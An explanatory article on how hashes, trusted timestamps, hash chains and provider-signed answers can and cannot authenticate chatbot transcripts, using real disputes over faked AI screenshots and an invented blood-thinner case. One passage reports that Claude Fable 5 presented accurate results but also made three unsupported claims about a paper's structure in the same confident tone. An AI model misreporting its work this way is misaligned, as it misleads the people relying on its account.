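# What cryptographic hashes and signatures can and cannot prove about AI conversation records

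## What people dispute about a chatbot record

A conversation record is any file, image or web page presented as showing what a user and an AI model wrote to each other. People post such records on social media, journalists quote them, and lawyers have begun to bring them to court. Most are easy to fake, and usually only the provider, the company that runs the model, has another copy. Cryptography, the mathematics of securing and authenticating data, has several tools that could help establish what a model wrote. The best known are the hash, a short value computed from a file that in practice changes if anything in the file changes, and the digital signature, a value that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone can check. A hash recorded last March can show that a file has not changed since then, but it cannot show that the file accurately reported the conversation, which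 is where most of the difficulty lies.

### Three disputes

On 18 June 2024, an X account named "hisvault.eth" posted what looked like an error message from OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. According to the Daily Dot (2024), an internet news site, the "origin" field contained "RU", the "prompt" field contained an order in Russian to argue for the Trump administration in English, and the error was that the ChatGPT credits had expired. The site largely treated the message as genuine but added that some people doubted whether OpenAI's product was involved at all.

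OpenAI concluded in October that the message could not have come from its models and that someone had probably written it by hand, most likely in the United States (*Hoax*, 2024). OpenAI noted that the text was not valid JSON (a standard format for exchanging data between programs) and got the model's name wrong. Although this exposure was fake, the account's earlier posts had come from OpenAI's models, which the operator had told to be argumentative about anything from motorcycles to the flat earth. The original post drew five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes, while posts about it spread at least a thousand times further.

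Some readers had reached the same conclusion on the day. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) preserves a community note, a correction that X users can attach to a post, whose writer argued that errors from the real API (the interface through which other programs call the model) have a different format. The archive also holds a reply whose writer objected that the cited documentation did not support that claim, and that the bot might have run through a third-party tool with its own error messages. The objection is reasonable, because a sloppy program between the bot and OpenAI could have wrapped a genuine error in broken JSON and misnamed the model. Only OpenAI's records of the account could rule that out, and the public could not inspect them.

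Google had a messier dispute a month earlier. On 14 May 2024 it brought AI Overviews, summaries that an AI model writes above the search results, to users across the United States. Within days people were sharing screenshots of absurd ones, such as advice to use glue to keep cheese on pizza or to eat a rock a day. Liz Reid, the head of Google's search business, replied in a blog post on 30 May. She conceded that some odd overviews, including the one about rocks, "certainly did show up", but wrote that a very large number of the screenshots were fakes. She said that dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression "never appeared", and advised anyone who came across such a screenshot to run the search themselves.

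Asking the chatbot the same question again can confirm that a strange answer was possible, but it can't rule the answer out. If the answer comes up, the service can evidently produce it. Avram Piltch got the advice to put glue on pizza this way for Tom's Hardware's *17 cringe-worthy Google AI answers demonstrate the problem with training*, but got the advice to eat rocks only after changing "eat" to "consume" in the question. If the answer doesn't come up, the service may still have given it earlier. Piltch warned readers that their results might differ from the published ones, because a model's answers vary at random and because Google was blocking the most controversial queries by hand. Business Insider reported that some of the stranger answers began to disappear after people had shared them. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* reported that the rock advice, which its reporter had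 confirmed firsthand, was gone within days.

Accounts also differ on how many of the widely shared screenshots were fake. An Associated Press story in Newsday put the number of widely shared fakes at "a few", while Platformer reported that many of the most viral screenshots were fake. Quartz's list of viral cases included an overview that suggested a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge, but a few lines later the article quoted Reid's statement that the answers about depression had never appeared.

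The last dispute began early in 2026, when a viral post on X claimed that Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, had banned a user, with a message about a report to the authorities. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic* reports that the company said the message was not real and denied banning legitimate accounts. The fake was plausible because Anthropic does ban people. Anthropic reports 52,000 appeals by banned users and 1,700 reversals for the second half of 2025, and it publishes a count of the material it reports on child-safety grounds. NDTV carried a chief technology officer's complaint that Anthropic had shut a firm out of Claude without explanation.

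In all three disputes, outsiders could find clues but had to rely on the company's word for the decisive step. The denials were probably honest, but a company that wanted to disown a real answer could have published the same statements.

### What a record consists of

People tend to post only the user's request and the model's answer, but a chatbot exchange also involves metadata, such as the time, the account and the name of the model. It also involves the context, which is everything the model received before it answered, including earlier turns, files, search results, whatever the service remembers about the user, and the system prompt. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider or an app developer places before the conversation, and the user usually doesn't see it.

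People can dispute even a full copy of a conversation. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, a proposal for verifiable chat transcripts, point out that users can regenerate an answer, edit an earlier question, delete messages and pursue several branches of one conversation, which leaves it unclear which version is the "true" history. They also observe that current services offer no reliable way to verify what a model generated, in which context and when.

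Records circulate in six common forms, which differ in what they leave out and in who could have changed them.

| Form | What it usually holds | Who could change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screenshot | The part of the conversation that fits on a screen | Whoever took it or passed it on |
| Copied text | The words alone | Anyone who handled it |
| Export (a file the service produces on request) | The user's conversations, often with dates | Whoever holds the file |
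| Shared link | A page on the provider's site showing a conversation | The provider |
| API log | Requests and answers saved by a developer's program, often with the system prompt | The developer |
| Provider's stored copy | Potentially everything, including hidden instructions | The provider |

### Six claims and one invented case

Suppose that a user publishes the transcript of a chat about her medicines. She takes a blood thinner, a drug that prevents clots, and in the transcript the chatbot tells her to stop taking it, which could bring on a stroke. The transcript is a text file with a date and the name of a model at the top. The provider denies that its chatbot wrote any such thing. The case is invented, but the real disputes above have the same shape. Someone who believes this transcript may believe any of six things about it:

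1. Integrity: the file is unchanged since some stated point, for instance since she sent it to a newspaper.
2. Date: the file existed by a given day. This would matter if the provider suggested that she made it up after reading about someone else's lawsuit.
3. Origin: the provider's service sent these words. The provider's denial is aimed here.
4. Model: the model named at the top computed the words. A service may pass some questions to a cheaper model, or insert a stock reply that no model wrote.
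5. Context: the record shows everything the model had received. She might have typed, ten turns earlier, that her surgeon wanted her off the drug before an operation.
6. Frequency: the model does this regularly. Perhaps it gives such advice to one patient in three, or perhaps she pressed the "regenerate" button 200 times to get it.

These claims can be true or false in almost any combination. A forged transcript has integrity as long as nobody alters it after the forger saves it. If the user ran a freely downloadable model on her own computer, the model claim could be true and the origin claim false, since no provider sent her anything. The origin claim can be true even when the record omits an earlier turn that reverses the meaning of the answer. The frequency claim can be true even when the record is fake. A forged screenshot of the rock diet, made in May 2024, would have shown something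 that Google's service really did. Frequency is also the only claim that no single record can establish, however well authenticated, because it concerns what the model does across many conversations.

People can also dispute whether the answer is true, which no method for authenticating records addresses. A signature can authenticate lethal advice as well as sound advice. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI systems that answer questions, gives an example from its own preparation. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, which was helping the author, presented accurate tables of results and, in the same exchange and the same confident tone, made three unsupported claims about the paper's structure. The author wants readers to accept the record of that session as genuine because it is evidence that the model made false claims.

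### Who may be lying

The person who presents the record is the obvious suspect. She may have invented the conversation, changed a word or cut a turn, all of which she could do in a text editor. In the blood-thinner case, she might want damages or attention, or she might misremember what she deleted before saving the file.

A go-between is any company or program that stands between the user and the provider, such as a health app built on someone else's model, a reseller of access or a browser extension. It can change the user's question or the model's answer without the user or the provider noticing. In the "Russian troll" affair, one of the account's posts contained an ableist insult. OpenAI found that its model had not generated the term, and some other process seems to have added it before the comment was posted. There was good evidence that OpenAI's model had written the account's replies,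 but it would have been wrong to hold OpenAI responsible for that word.

Xing and colleagues stress that providers alone control how conversation histories are stored and presented, so the other side in a dispute cannot independently check whether a record is genuine or complete. A provider can delete an answer, change its copy or deny everything, and it may face liability if it leaves the record intact or admits to it. Providers sometimes don't disclose how their services behave. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic at first covertly limited the model's use for AI research.

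A method that stops one of these parties from falsifying a record may not stop another. If the provider signs its answers, a user can no longer forge one, but the provider can still sign a false record. If a user hashes her transcript as soon as the chat ends, she can later show that she has not altered it since, but not that she left it unaltered before hashing it. Two parties may also work together, as when a user owns the app through which she reached the model.

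### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

A hash function takes data of any length and returns a value of fixed length, called a digest. The widely used SHA-256 returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same data always give the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. Anyone who kept a file's digest can recompute it later to see whether the file has changed. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* uses hashes this way. Its author keeps the session record in a frozen folder with a hash manifest, a list of the files' digests, and offers the record to reviewers on request. If the digests match, a reviewer knows that the files are the ones the author listed, but must still take the author's word that Claude Fable 5 wrote the passages in them.

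A key pair consists of two numbers that a program generates together, a secret key and a public key. The owner guards the secret key and publishes the public key. No known method can feasibly work out the secret key from the public one on today's computers. Anyone can generate a key pair in a fraction of a second, and nothing in the numbers ties them to a person or a company.

To sign a file, the owner of a secret key runs a signing program on the file (in practice usually on its hash) and the key, which produces a short value called the signature. Anyone can then check the signature with a program that takes the file, the signature and the matching public key. The check fails if even one character of the file has changed. If it succeeds, someone with access to the secret key signed exactly this file, though that person may have stolen the key. The check does not show when they signed it,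 because a signer can write any date into the file.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a given name until a given date. The signer is a certificate authority, an organisation whose business is to check such links. Web browsers come with a built-in list of authorities whose signatures they accept, and they check a site's certificate whenever they open a secure connection. For an ordinary website, the authority checks little more than that the applicant controls the domain name. An impostor with a similar-looking domain can therefore get a valid certificate for it, so anyone checking a signature still has to read the name and know which name to expect.

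## Hashes and timestamps

A hash is the easiest of these tools to use. Most computers come with a program that computes one, and the user needs no account, key or help from the provider. People who want to preserve a chatbot's answer therefore often hash it first, and some also attach a timestamp as evidence that the file existed by a certain date.

### How hard SHA-256 is to cheat

Standards writers publish the SHA-256 digests of known inputs so that programmers can check their software. For the three letters "abc" the digest is:

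`ba7816bf 8f01cfea 414140de 5dae2223 b00361a3 96177a9c b410ff61 f20015ad`

Eastlake and Hansen (2011), in *SHAs, HMAC-SHAs, and HKDF*, use the string "abc" as the first SHA-256 test in their published code. DI Management's *Test vectors for SHA-1, SHA-2 and SHA-3* lists the digest of "abc" too, along with the digest of a text of about a gigabyte. Both digests are 64 characters long.

Possible files far outnumber digests, so some files must share one. NIST's *Hash Functions*, a page by the US standards institute, puts finding any two inputs with the same digest at about 2^128 attempts, and finding an input for a given digest at about 2^256. The first task is easier because a searcher can compare each new file with all the earlier ones. Even so, a machine that tried a billion billion files a second would need roughly ten trillion years to find a matching pair.

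The relevant figure depends on who is cheating. A user who writes a transcript herself could try to prepare a harmless version and a damaging version with the same digest and swap them later, which would take about 2^128 attempts. A provider trying to replace her file would have to match a digest it did not choose, which takes about 2^256 attempts, or slightly fewer if her file is very long. Neither attack is feasible. NIST puts the work of finding a matching pair for the older function SHA-1 below 2^80, and it stopped allowing SHA-1 for digital signatures at the end of 2013. Anyone who relies on an old digest should check which function produced it.

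### Why one conversation can have many hashes

SHA-256 works on bytes, the numbers in which a computer stores text, while people judge whether two transcripts are the same by reading them. Consider two ways of writing the same data in JSON:

```
{"drug": "warfarin", "dose": 5.0}
{"dose":5,"drug":"warfarin"}
```

Most programs would treat these lines as equivalent, but their digests are unrelated because the spacing, field order and way the number is written differ. Some differences are invisible on the screen. Windows programs traditionally end a line with two characters, and Mac and Linux programs with one. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, allows "é" as a single character or as an "e" followed by an accent. Someone who opens a transcript in another editor and saves it again may change its digest without changing a word, and so appear to have forged it.

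The simplest remedy is to keep the original file and never save over it. A program that stores a conversation in a database and has to rebuild the file later can't do that, so it needs a canonical form, a set of rules that gives the same data the same bytes every time. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, RFC 8785, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines one for JSON. Its rules remove the spaces between elements, sort the fields by name and allow only one way to write each number and special character. They turn both lines above into the second one. They leave the items of a list in their original order, which suits conversations because the order of the turns matters.

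The scheme leaves the text inside a message unchanged, so the digests still differ if one program stores "é" as one character and another stores it as two, or if the programs use different line endings within an answer. Rundgren and colleagues therefore require every program to pass the text on exactly as it came. But the scheme does round numbers to the precision that JavaScript uses, so two very long account numbers that differ only in the last digit can end up the same. Storing long numbers as text avoids this.

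Structure also lets the digest cover who wrote each sentence. If the woman hashes only the words of the chat, without marking who wrote what, someone can present the last sentence of her question as the first sentence of the answer, and the digest will still match because the file is unchanged. If the record has separate fields for the question and the answer, moving a sentence from one to the other changes the digest.

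### Chaining the turns

A hash chain links the parts of a conversation so that each digest depends on everything before it. For three turns, each consisting of a question and its answer, the calculation is:

```
h1 = SHA-256(turn 1)
h2 = SHA-256(h1 + turn 2)
h3 = SHA-256(h2 + turn 3)
```

The plus sign means that the program puts the two pieces one after the other before hashing them. Suppose the woman mentioned in turn 2 that her surgeon wanted her off the blood thinner before an operation, and someone later deletes that remark. Turn 2 now gives a different h2, and because h3 is calculated from h2, h3 changes too, even though nobody touched turn 3. Anyone who kept the original h3 can see that the conversation has changed, and anyone who kept all three digests can also see that the first change is in turn 2, because h1 still matches and h2 doesn't. Xing and colleagues propose verifiable transcripts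 that use such chains, where each question-and-answer pair includes the hash of the pair before it.

The chain has two weaknesses. First, someone who edits turn 2 can recompute h2 and h3 in a fraction of a second, and the new chain is as consistent as the old one. The edit can be detected only if somebody else kept the old h3. Second, if someone deletes turn 3, the first two turns and h2 still form a valid chain, so a checker has to know where the conversation ended to detect the deletion.

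*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes attaching signed evidence to the answers of AI services. Many services send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it. The design numbers these pieces, chains their hashes and starts the chain from a hash of the user's request, which ties the answer to the question. A signed statement on the last piece marks the end. The user's software can then detect missing, added or reordered pieces, as well as an answer that stops early.

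### A forged transcript has a hash too

Now suppose that the woman never had the conversation. She types a made-up transcript in a text editor, computes its SHA-256 digest and posts the digest online. A month later she gives the file to a newspaper, which recomputes the digest and finds that it matches, even though the conversation never took place.

SHA-256 has not failed here. *Secure Hash Standard* (Dang), the US government's specification, describes digests as a way to detect "whether messages have been changed since the digests were generated". To interpret a matching hash, one therefore has to know who computed it, when, and from what. The blood-thinner case has at least four possibilities.

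| Who computed the hash | From what | What a later match shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user, that evening | The text she copied or typed | Her file is the same as that evening |
| The newspaper, on receipt | The file she sent | Nobody has changed the file since it arrived |
| A health app, during the chat | The messages that passed through the app | The record is the same as the app's, which the app may have altered |
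| The provider, as it sent the answer | Its own record, perhaps including the system prompt | The record is the same as the provider's, which may be false |

A digest protects a file only against people who can't change the digest. If both are on the same website, whoever replaces the file can replace the digest too, so the woman would do better to send hers to several people on the day.

Within these limits, comparing hashes can settle a dispute. If the newspaper and the provider disagree about whether a reporter altered the file, they can check it against the newspaper's digest from the day of receipt. The US rules of evidence let a qualified person compare hashes to certify that a copy matches its original.

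### Trusted timestamps

The woman can say that she computed her digest on the evening of the chat, but the digest contains no date, so she needs someone else to vouch for the time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually known as RFC 3161, describes how a time-stamping authority can do so. She sends the authority her digest. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result with a key it uses only for this purpose, and sends it back. Years later, anyone with her file can recompute the digest, compare it with the one in the signed reply, and check the authority's signature.

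The authority never receives the transcript, which protects the woman's privacy, and the protocol does not allow it to examine the digest beyond checking its length. It therefore cannot vouch for anything in the file. The reply also does not identify the person who requested it, so a timestamp alone shows that the file existed on that date, but not that the woman had it.

All of this depends on the authority's clock and honesty, since a dishonest authority could sign a false time. The standard sets no overall security requirements for authorities and leaves users to decide whether an authority's published policies are good enough. Setting one up is easy because the free OpenSSL software includes a command that acts as a basic authority, according to the Ubuntu Linux manual. The woman could create a correctly formatted timestamp on her own laptop, but it would have no value as evidence.

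Public anchoring reduces the need to trust one authority. OpenTimestamps, a free service created by Peter Todd, a developer of the Bitcoin software, places digests in Bitcoin's public ledger. Computers around the world keep copies of this ledger. It grows in blocks, and each block carries an approximate time and the hash of the block before it, so the ledger is itself a hash chain. Stamping a file takes four steps:

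1. The user's software hashes the file on her own computer.
2. It sends a value derived from that hash to a public server.
3. The server combines all the values that arrive within a second into one digest (using a structure called a Merkle tree) and passes it to a so-called calendar server, which undertakes to get it into a Bitcoin transaction.
4. Once the transaction is in a block, the user can download a proof, a short list of calculations that lead from her file to that block.

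Anyone can check the proof by repeating the calculations, and the result won't match the block if the file has changed. The server cannot forge a date, but it can go offline before the user has downloaded the complete proof. Todd estimates that the time in a block is very likely right to within two or three hours and almost certainly right to within a day. That is precise enough for most disputes about a transcript, but not for showing which of two messages in a chat came first.

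According to a talk at SFSCON (2025), a free-software conference, dozens of companies use the service. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reports that Todd stamped all 750 million files of the Internet Archive, a library of old web pages, books and films. Since then, not even the archive can change one of those files unnoticed. But if someone altered a file before it was stamped, the stamp protects the altered version.

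### When a date helps

A timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain time. It does not prove how much earlier the file was created, or that a date typed at the top of the transcript is correct. If a transcript is dated 3 March but was timestamped on 2 May, the timestamp proves only that the file existed by 2 May.

Whether the timestamp helps her depends on what else had happened by then. Todd gives the example of a two-year-old snapshot of a defendant's website in a public archive. A timestamp does not make the snapshot authentic, but it limits who could plausibly have tampered with it, since hardly anyone would have broken into the archive long before there was a lawsuit to win. The same reasoning applies to the transcript if, for example, the woman had her stroke on 20 March and read about another patient's lawsuit in April. If she stamped the file on 3 March, she would have had to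 forge it before she had any injury to complain of, but a stamp from 2 May would not make the provider's suspicion any less reasonable.

A timestamp from before the means of forgery existed may help show that a video is real, but it is useless for a chat transcript, which anyone with a text editor could always have forged. For a transcript, the argument has to be that the timestamp predates any motive to forge it, and some people have a motive early. Todd's example is a cryptocurrency that comes with a community apparently two years old. Its creators could have spent those two years making valid timestamps for things the public never saw.

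An early date occasionally supports the claim about origin. If the woman timestamped her transcript in March, and in May other users independently reported the same peculiar wording from the same chatbot, the match is evidence that her wording came from the chatbot too. The timestamp shows that she didn't copy it from their reports.

### Guessing what a hash hides

The woman's transcript contains her medical history, so she may want to fix its contents now but publish it only if the case goes to court. She can do this by posting only the digest. A digest used this way is a commitment, a published value that fixes data without revealing them. If she later shows the transcript, anyone can check it against the digest.

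A digest may not hide a short or predictable text, because an attacker can hash each likely text and look for a match. Someone who sees the digest of "abc" and suspects that the input is three lower-case letters has only 17,576 combinations to try. The figure of 2^256 applies only when the attacker knows nothing about the input. Chatbots' stock replies and forms with a few blanks are predictable. If an attacker knew everything in the woman's file except the drug, the dose and the date, then a thousand drugs, fifty doses and a year of dates would make about 18 million candidates, which a laptop can hash in under a minute.

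She can defend against guessing by adding a nonce, a long random number, to the file before hashing it and keeping the nonce secret until she reveals the file. With a nonce of 128 bits, an attacker who has guessed the whole text correctly still has 2^128 possible numbers to try. A nonce also prevents an observer from noticing that two people, or one person twice, committed to the same text.

Some nonces do not give this protection. The one in RFC 3161 is sent alongside the digest to show that the authority's reply is fresh, so it hides nothing. OpenTimestamps mixes in a random value, and Spark's *Bitcoin Timestamp Server* gives privacy as the reason. But in Todd's sample proofs, the program adds this value after hashing the file, and the proof also contains the plain hash of the file. The public server receives nothing useful, but anyone to whom the woman gives the proof can test guesses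 against that hash. She would be safer adding a line of random characters to the transcript itself before hashing it.

### Committing to every version

Commitments allow another trick, which a nonce does nothing to stop. On the evening of 3 March the woman could write two transcripts, one in which the chatbot tells her to stop the drug and one in which it tells her to keep taking it, and stamp both. Later she reveals whichever suits her and deletes the other. Todd makes this point about chat logs: a person who had known which statements would matter could have stamped two conflicting versions. The trick grows easily. Someone who wants to have "predicted" the answers to ten yes-or-no questions needs 1,024 files, one for each combination. (Pressing "regenerate" until a chatbot gives the desired answer is a relative of this trick, but there the chatbot really did write the answer.)

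The features that make timestamps cheap and private also make it hard to detect when one person has timestamped many files. OpenTimestamps is free and requires no registration, and Todd points out that a user can stamp 10,000 files with a single Bitcoin transaction. The proof for one file contains other digests but doesn't show whose they are. An RFC 3161 authority gives each timestamp a unique serial number, but the timestamps don't name the requester, so the serial numbers don't show how many timestamps one person obtained.

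A public register of commitments would change this if courts or newspapers accepted only commitments listed there under the name of the person who made them. The woman could still register two transcripts, but when she revealed one, everybody would see that there was another from the same evening and could ask her to open it. If she refused, they could take her refusal into account. Researchers similarly register drug trials before they start, so that others can notice if the results never appear.

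Such a register would show how often a person saved her chats, though not what they said. The woman could register the second transcript in a friend's name unless someone checked identities. The register would work better if the app or the provider automatically made one entry for every conversation, because she couldn't then choose what to register, but everyone would have to trust the company to enter the conversations as they happened. Whoever ran the register could also drop an entry or show different lists to different people, and outsiders couldn't detect this from an ordinary list of digests.

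## Signatures by the AI provider

A user who hashes her own transcript can show only that her version of the conversation hasn't changed since she hashed it. If the provider signed every answer as it sent it, she would also have signatures she could not have made herself. In the blood-thinner case, the newspaper could check the signature with the provider's public key, and the provider could not plausibly deny having sent the words.

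In 2023 a blog post from the Harvard Library Innovation Lab, part of Harvard's law school library, proposed adding a "Download" button to ChatGPT that would give the user a signed file, while OpenAI kept a copy. The post opens with a screenshot of a ChatGPT answer and a second screenshot that the author had edited to show a different answer. The signed file could record the model, the time and the prompt, whether a safeguard had been triggered, and whether the exchange belonged to a longer discussion. The author warned that such details might reveal too much about what users had typed. The post also proposed a "hashes common", a shared database where providers would record the fingerprint and date of everything their models produced, so that the public could look up a text. The lookup would work only as well as the techniques for matching slightly altered copies.

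The blogger meawoppl argued in 2026 that the large AI companies could add signatures with an afternoon of engineering but don't for commercial reasons. A customer could pass a signed contract review to a hundred other people, who could all trust it without paying the company. That motive is a guess, and perhaps a weak one, because most answers are useful only to the person who asked. Providers may hesitate simply because every signature could be used as evidence against them.

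### How AEX ties an answer to its question

By 2026 several people had published designs detailed enough to build. Guan's AEX, whose chained hashes the previous section described, is among the most complete. In AEX, the user's software first adds an "attestation" field to its request. The field can hold a nonce, a rule for which parts of the request the signature must cover, and a flag that makes the signature required. If the flag is set, a service that can't sign should return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

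The service then computes two commitments:

```
request_commit = SHA-256("AEX-REQ-V1" + canonical(rule, covered fields, nonce))
output_commit  = SHA-256("AEX-RESP-V1" + canonical(answer))
```

"Canonical" stands for the JSON Canonicalization Scheme. The label at the front prevents anyone from passing off a hash of a request as a hash of an answer. The service signs a short object containing both commitments, the nonce, its own name and an identifier for its key, and attaches the result to the answer.

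To check it, the woman's software recomputes both commitments from the request and answer it saved, compares them with the signed ones, and verifies the signature. If she has changed "keep taking" to "stop taking" in the answer, the output commitment no longer matches. The request commitment matters just as much, because "Yes, you can stop" would be harmless advice if she had asked about vitamin tablets.

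The user's software chooses how much of the request to cover, because companies that pass requests along often add harmless fields, such as a tracking number. AEX has three modes:

- `full` covers the whole request.
- `top_level_exclude` covers everything except the fields that the software names.
- `top_level_include` covers only the fields that the software names, and also records which of them were absent.

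Suppose her software uses `top_level_include` for the model, the messages and the tools, and sends no tools. If a go-between adds a search tool, the provider hashes a request that contains that tool, and her check fails. This mode is also the easiest to misuse, because a rule that covered only the model's name would leave her question unprotected. The rule is part of the hashed data, so she can't later claim it was stricter, but a newspaper would have to read the rule before relying on the signature.

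For an answer that arrives in pieces, the calculation is:

```
r = request_commit
e = commitment to the rewritten request (or r, if nobody rewrote it)

chain_0 = SHA-256("AEX-STREAM-V1" + r + e)
h_i     = SHA-256("AEX-CHUNK-V1" + i + canonical(piece i))
chain_i = SHA-256(chain_(i-1) + h_i)

output_commit = chain_n, where n is the number of pieces
```

Suppose the provider sends an answer in three pieces, "Stop taking warfarin", "five days before surgery" and "if your surgeon agrees", and signs chain_3, the hash that covers all three. If someone deletes the last piece and attaches the signature to the second, the user's software computes chain_2, which doesn't match the signed hash. The provider may also sign checkpoints during the answer, so that the user can prove what she received if the rest never arrives. But a checkpoint after the first piece would give her a genuine signature on "Stop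 taking warfarin" alone, so anyone who examines a record has to check whether the signature marks the end of the answer.

Guan tested a prototype on one computer with a simulated provider. Verification succeeded in all 100 timed runs and typically took between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the type of answer. This test doesn't show what would go wrong at a real provider, but the arithmetic clearly takes little time.

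### Go-betweens that rewrite text

A health app might add instructions to the woman's question and shorten the answer before displaying it. Either change would invalidate a simple signature, even if the app had told its users about it. AEX therefore lets a go-between such as the app sign a receipt for each change.

A receipt for a rewritten question contains commitments to both the incoming and the outgoing request. If two companies rewrite the question in turn, their receipts must form a chain from the woman's own request to the one the provider answered. Every receipt must use her covering rule and nonce, so that no go-between can weaken the rule.

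The provider signs a commitment to the original text of its answer, and the app signs a receipt that links this commitment to one for the text it displayed. The woman's software checks the signatures and links without seeing the original, so it can detect that the app changed the answer, but not how. If the app had cut "if your surgeon agrees", the signatures and links would still verify, and Guan states that an accepted rewrite need not be correct or reasonable. The receipts would still help to assign blame, because the provider could publish its original answer and anyone could match it to the receipt, which would show that the app removed the words. An app could try to hide its edits by not signing a receipt, but then the provider's signature would not match the displayed text.

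*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower scheme in which the provider signs only the commands that an AI agent will carry out. This would protect the woman's computer but not her transcript.

### AIRP and llm_sign

*The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) takes a different approach, modelled on the systems that authenticate email. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. Such drafts carry no official approval, and this one expires in February 2027.

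An AIRP seal is a signature over the exact bytes of the answer, together with the names of the provider and model, the time, a hash of the request and a random number supplied by the user's software. The software must not change spaces or line endings before checking the signature because, according to Flores, two programs that extract "the text" by their own rules may disagree about whether a valid signature is valid. Users must therefore keep the answer as it arrived, not a copy pasted into a document. For a streamed answer, the provider sends one seal before the text and another after it. The opening seal lets software reject an unknown model or a withdrawn key before displaying any text. In the two streaming formats that the draft describes, the closing seal covers the visible answer but not the model's reasoning or its calls to tools.

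The other half of AIRP is a register, a signed list of each provider's models, its public keys, and the internet addresses from which it serves the models. Each provider also publishes a hash of its keys in the DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. To insert a false key, a forger would need both the registrar's signing key and control of the provider's domain.

Flores considers a reseller that charges for one model and secretly uses a cheaper one. If the reseller passes on the seal, the user can see the cheaper model's name in it. If the reseller removes the seal, the user's software detects that it is missing, provided that the model's maker has declared that it seals everything. The reseller can't make a seal for the expensive model because it doesn't have the key.

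The Python package *llm_sign* needs no register. The provider signs each question and answer with the key that already secures its website and attaches its web certificate. The user's software checks the certificate much as a browser would. Operators of vLLM, a free program for running openly available models, can turn on *llm_sign* with a few settings, but it then signs only answers sent in one piece. Anyone who steals the website's key can forge answers as well as impersonate the site. Web certificates last only months, and the usual check rejects expired ones, so in a lawsuit two years later the woman might need a trusted timestamp to show that the signature was made before the certificate expired.

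| | AEX | AIRP | llm_sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the signature covers | Hashes of the request and answer in canonical form | The answer's exact bytes and a hash of the request | The request and the answer |
| Source of the public key | A file at the signer's web address | A signed register, checked against the provider's DNS record | The provider's web certificate |
| Streamed answers | Chained hashes and a final signature | One seal before the text and one after | Not in vLLM |
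| Go-between changes the answer | Signed receipts can account for it | The seal fails | The signature fails |
| Working software | Prototype with a simulated provider | Checking software and a mock signer | Python package, with support in vLLM |

Two other drafts from the same standards process also use this idea. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026) describes a signed receipt that anyone with the signer's public key can check offline. Sharif's draft combines signed answers with signatures on the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

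### What the large providers offer

None of the large AI companies appears to sign its answers. In August 2026 Flores knew of no provider of any size that did, and in November Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) acknowledged that users cannot check which model answered them. Anyone hosting open models with vLLM could turn on llm_sign today, but it is off by default.

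The companies' documentation uses the word "signature" to mean something else. In an example response in Anthropic's documentation, the model's reasoning has a field called "signature", but its answer does not. AWS's *Thinking encryption*, which covers Claude on Amazon's cloud service, explains that the field holds the full reasoning in encrypted form. When a developer sends it back with the next question, the API uses it to verify that Claude wrote the reasoning. OpenAI offers encrypted reasoning for developers who don't want the company to store their conversations. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes a similar field for Gemini. According to Google Cloud, these values never expire, but they work only with the family and class of model that produced them.

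The cryptographer Matthew Green tested encrypted reasoning blocks from Anthropic and OpenAI for *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. Changing the encrypted data always caused an error, but Green found no real signature in Anthropic's field. Both companies seem to use encryption that lets the holder of a secret key detect tampering. Nobody else has the key, so a newspaper could not check a block itself.

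If the provider's API accepts a block, that is weak evidence that the conversation record is genuine, because Green copied unaltered blocks into other conversations, and even into other accounts, without an error. In one test, GPT-5.5 repeated a social security number that had appeared only in a block from a different account. A forger could therefore take a genuine block from any chat and place it beside an invented answer. OpenAI's checks may be stricter in some settings. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, February 2026) described failures at LiteLLM, a program that distributes requests among AI services, when it sent OpenAI's encrypted blocks back under a different organisation's key. Green and LiteLLM may have used different kinds of account, or OpenAI may have changed its rules in between. Outsiders can't tell, since only OpenAI can see how it checks a block.

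Anthropic is working on a stronger method. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that Anthropic has publicly committed to a prototype for provably "signing" model outputs. In November, Anthropic published FlashProve, a research system for proving which model computed an answer. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported that no AI company, including Anthropic, had plans to deploy it.

### What a valid signature leaves open

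Guan notes that AEX cannot prove that an answer is true, that the provider used a particular set of weights, that it added no hidden prompt, or that the signer was honest. If the signer is malicious, the signature proves only that this signer made the statement. Flores adds that a seal is still valid when the provider signs a false model name. Vague names are a problem even when the provider is honest, because a provider that runs several versions under one name can switch between them unnoticed. Flores therefore recommends a separate name for each fixed set of weights.

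For the woman, a valid signature would prove that the provider sent these words. The provider would supply the time on it. The request hash would cover what her software sent, but not what the provider added afterwards. If she had used the API, the hash would not show that earlier "answers" in the conversation came from the model, because the caller supplies those too. On an ordinary chat website, the page that sends her question is the provider's own program, so she would need separate software to choose the random number, check the signature and save it.

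Flores responds to the problem of the dishonest signer by arguing that a signature makes lying riskier for the signer. A company can deny having made an unsigned false claim, but a signed one gives the person it deceived a "durable, attributable artifact". This is a good argument when something else can expose the lie. If an employee leaked records showing that a provider had sold a small model under a large model's name, every customer with a signed answer could prove what the company had told them. Without a leak or an independent test, a signed lie is as hard to detect as an unsigned one.

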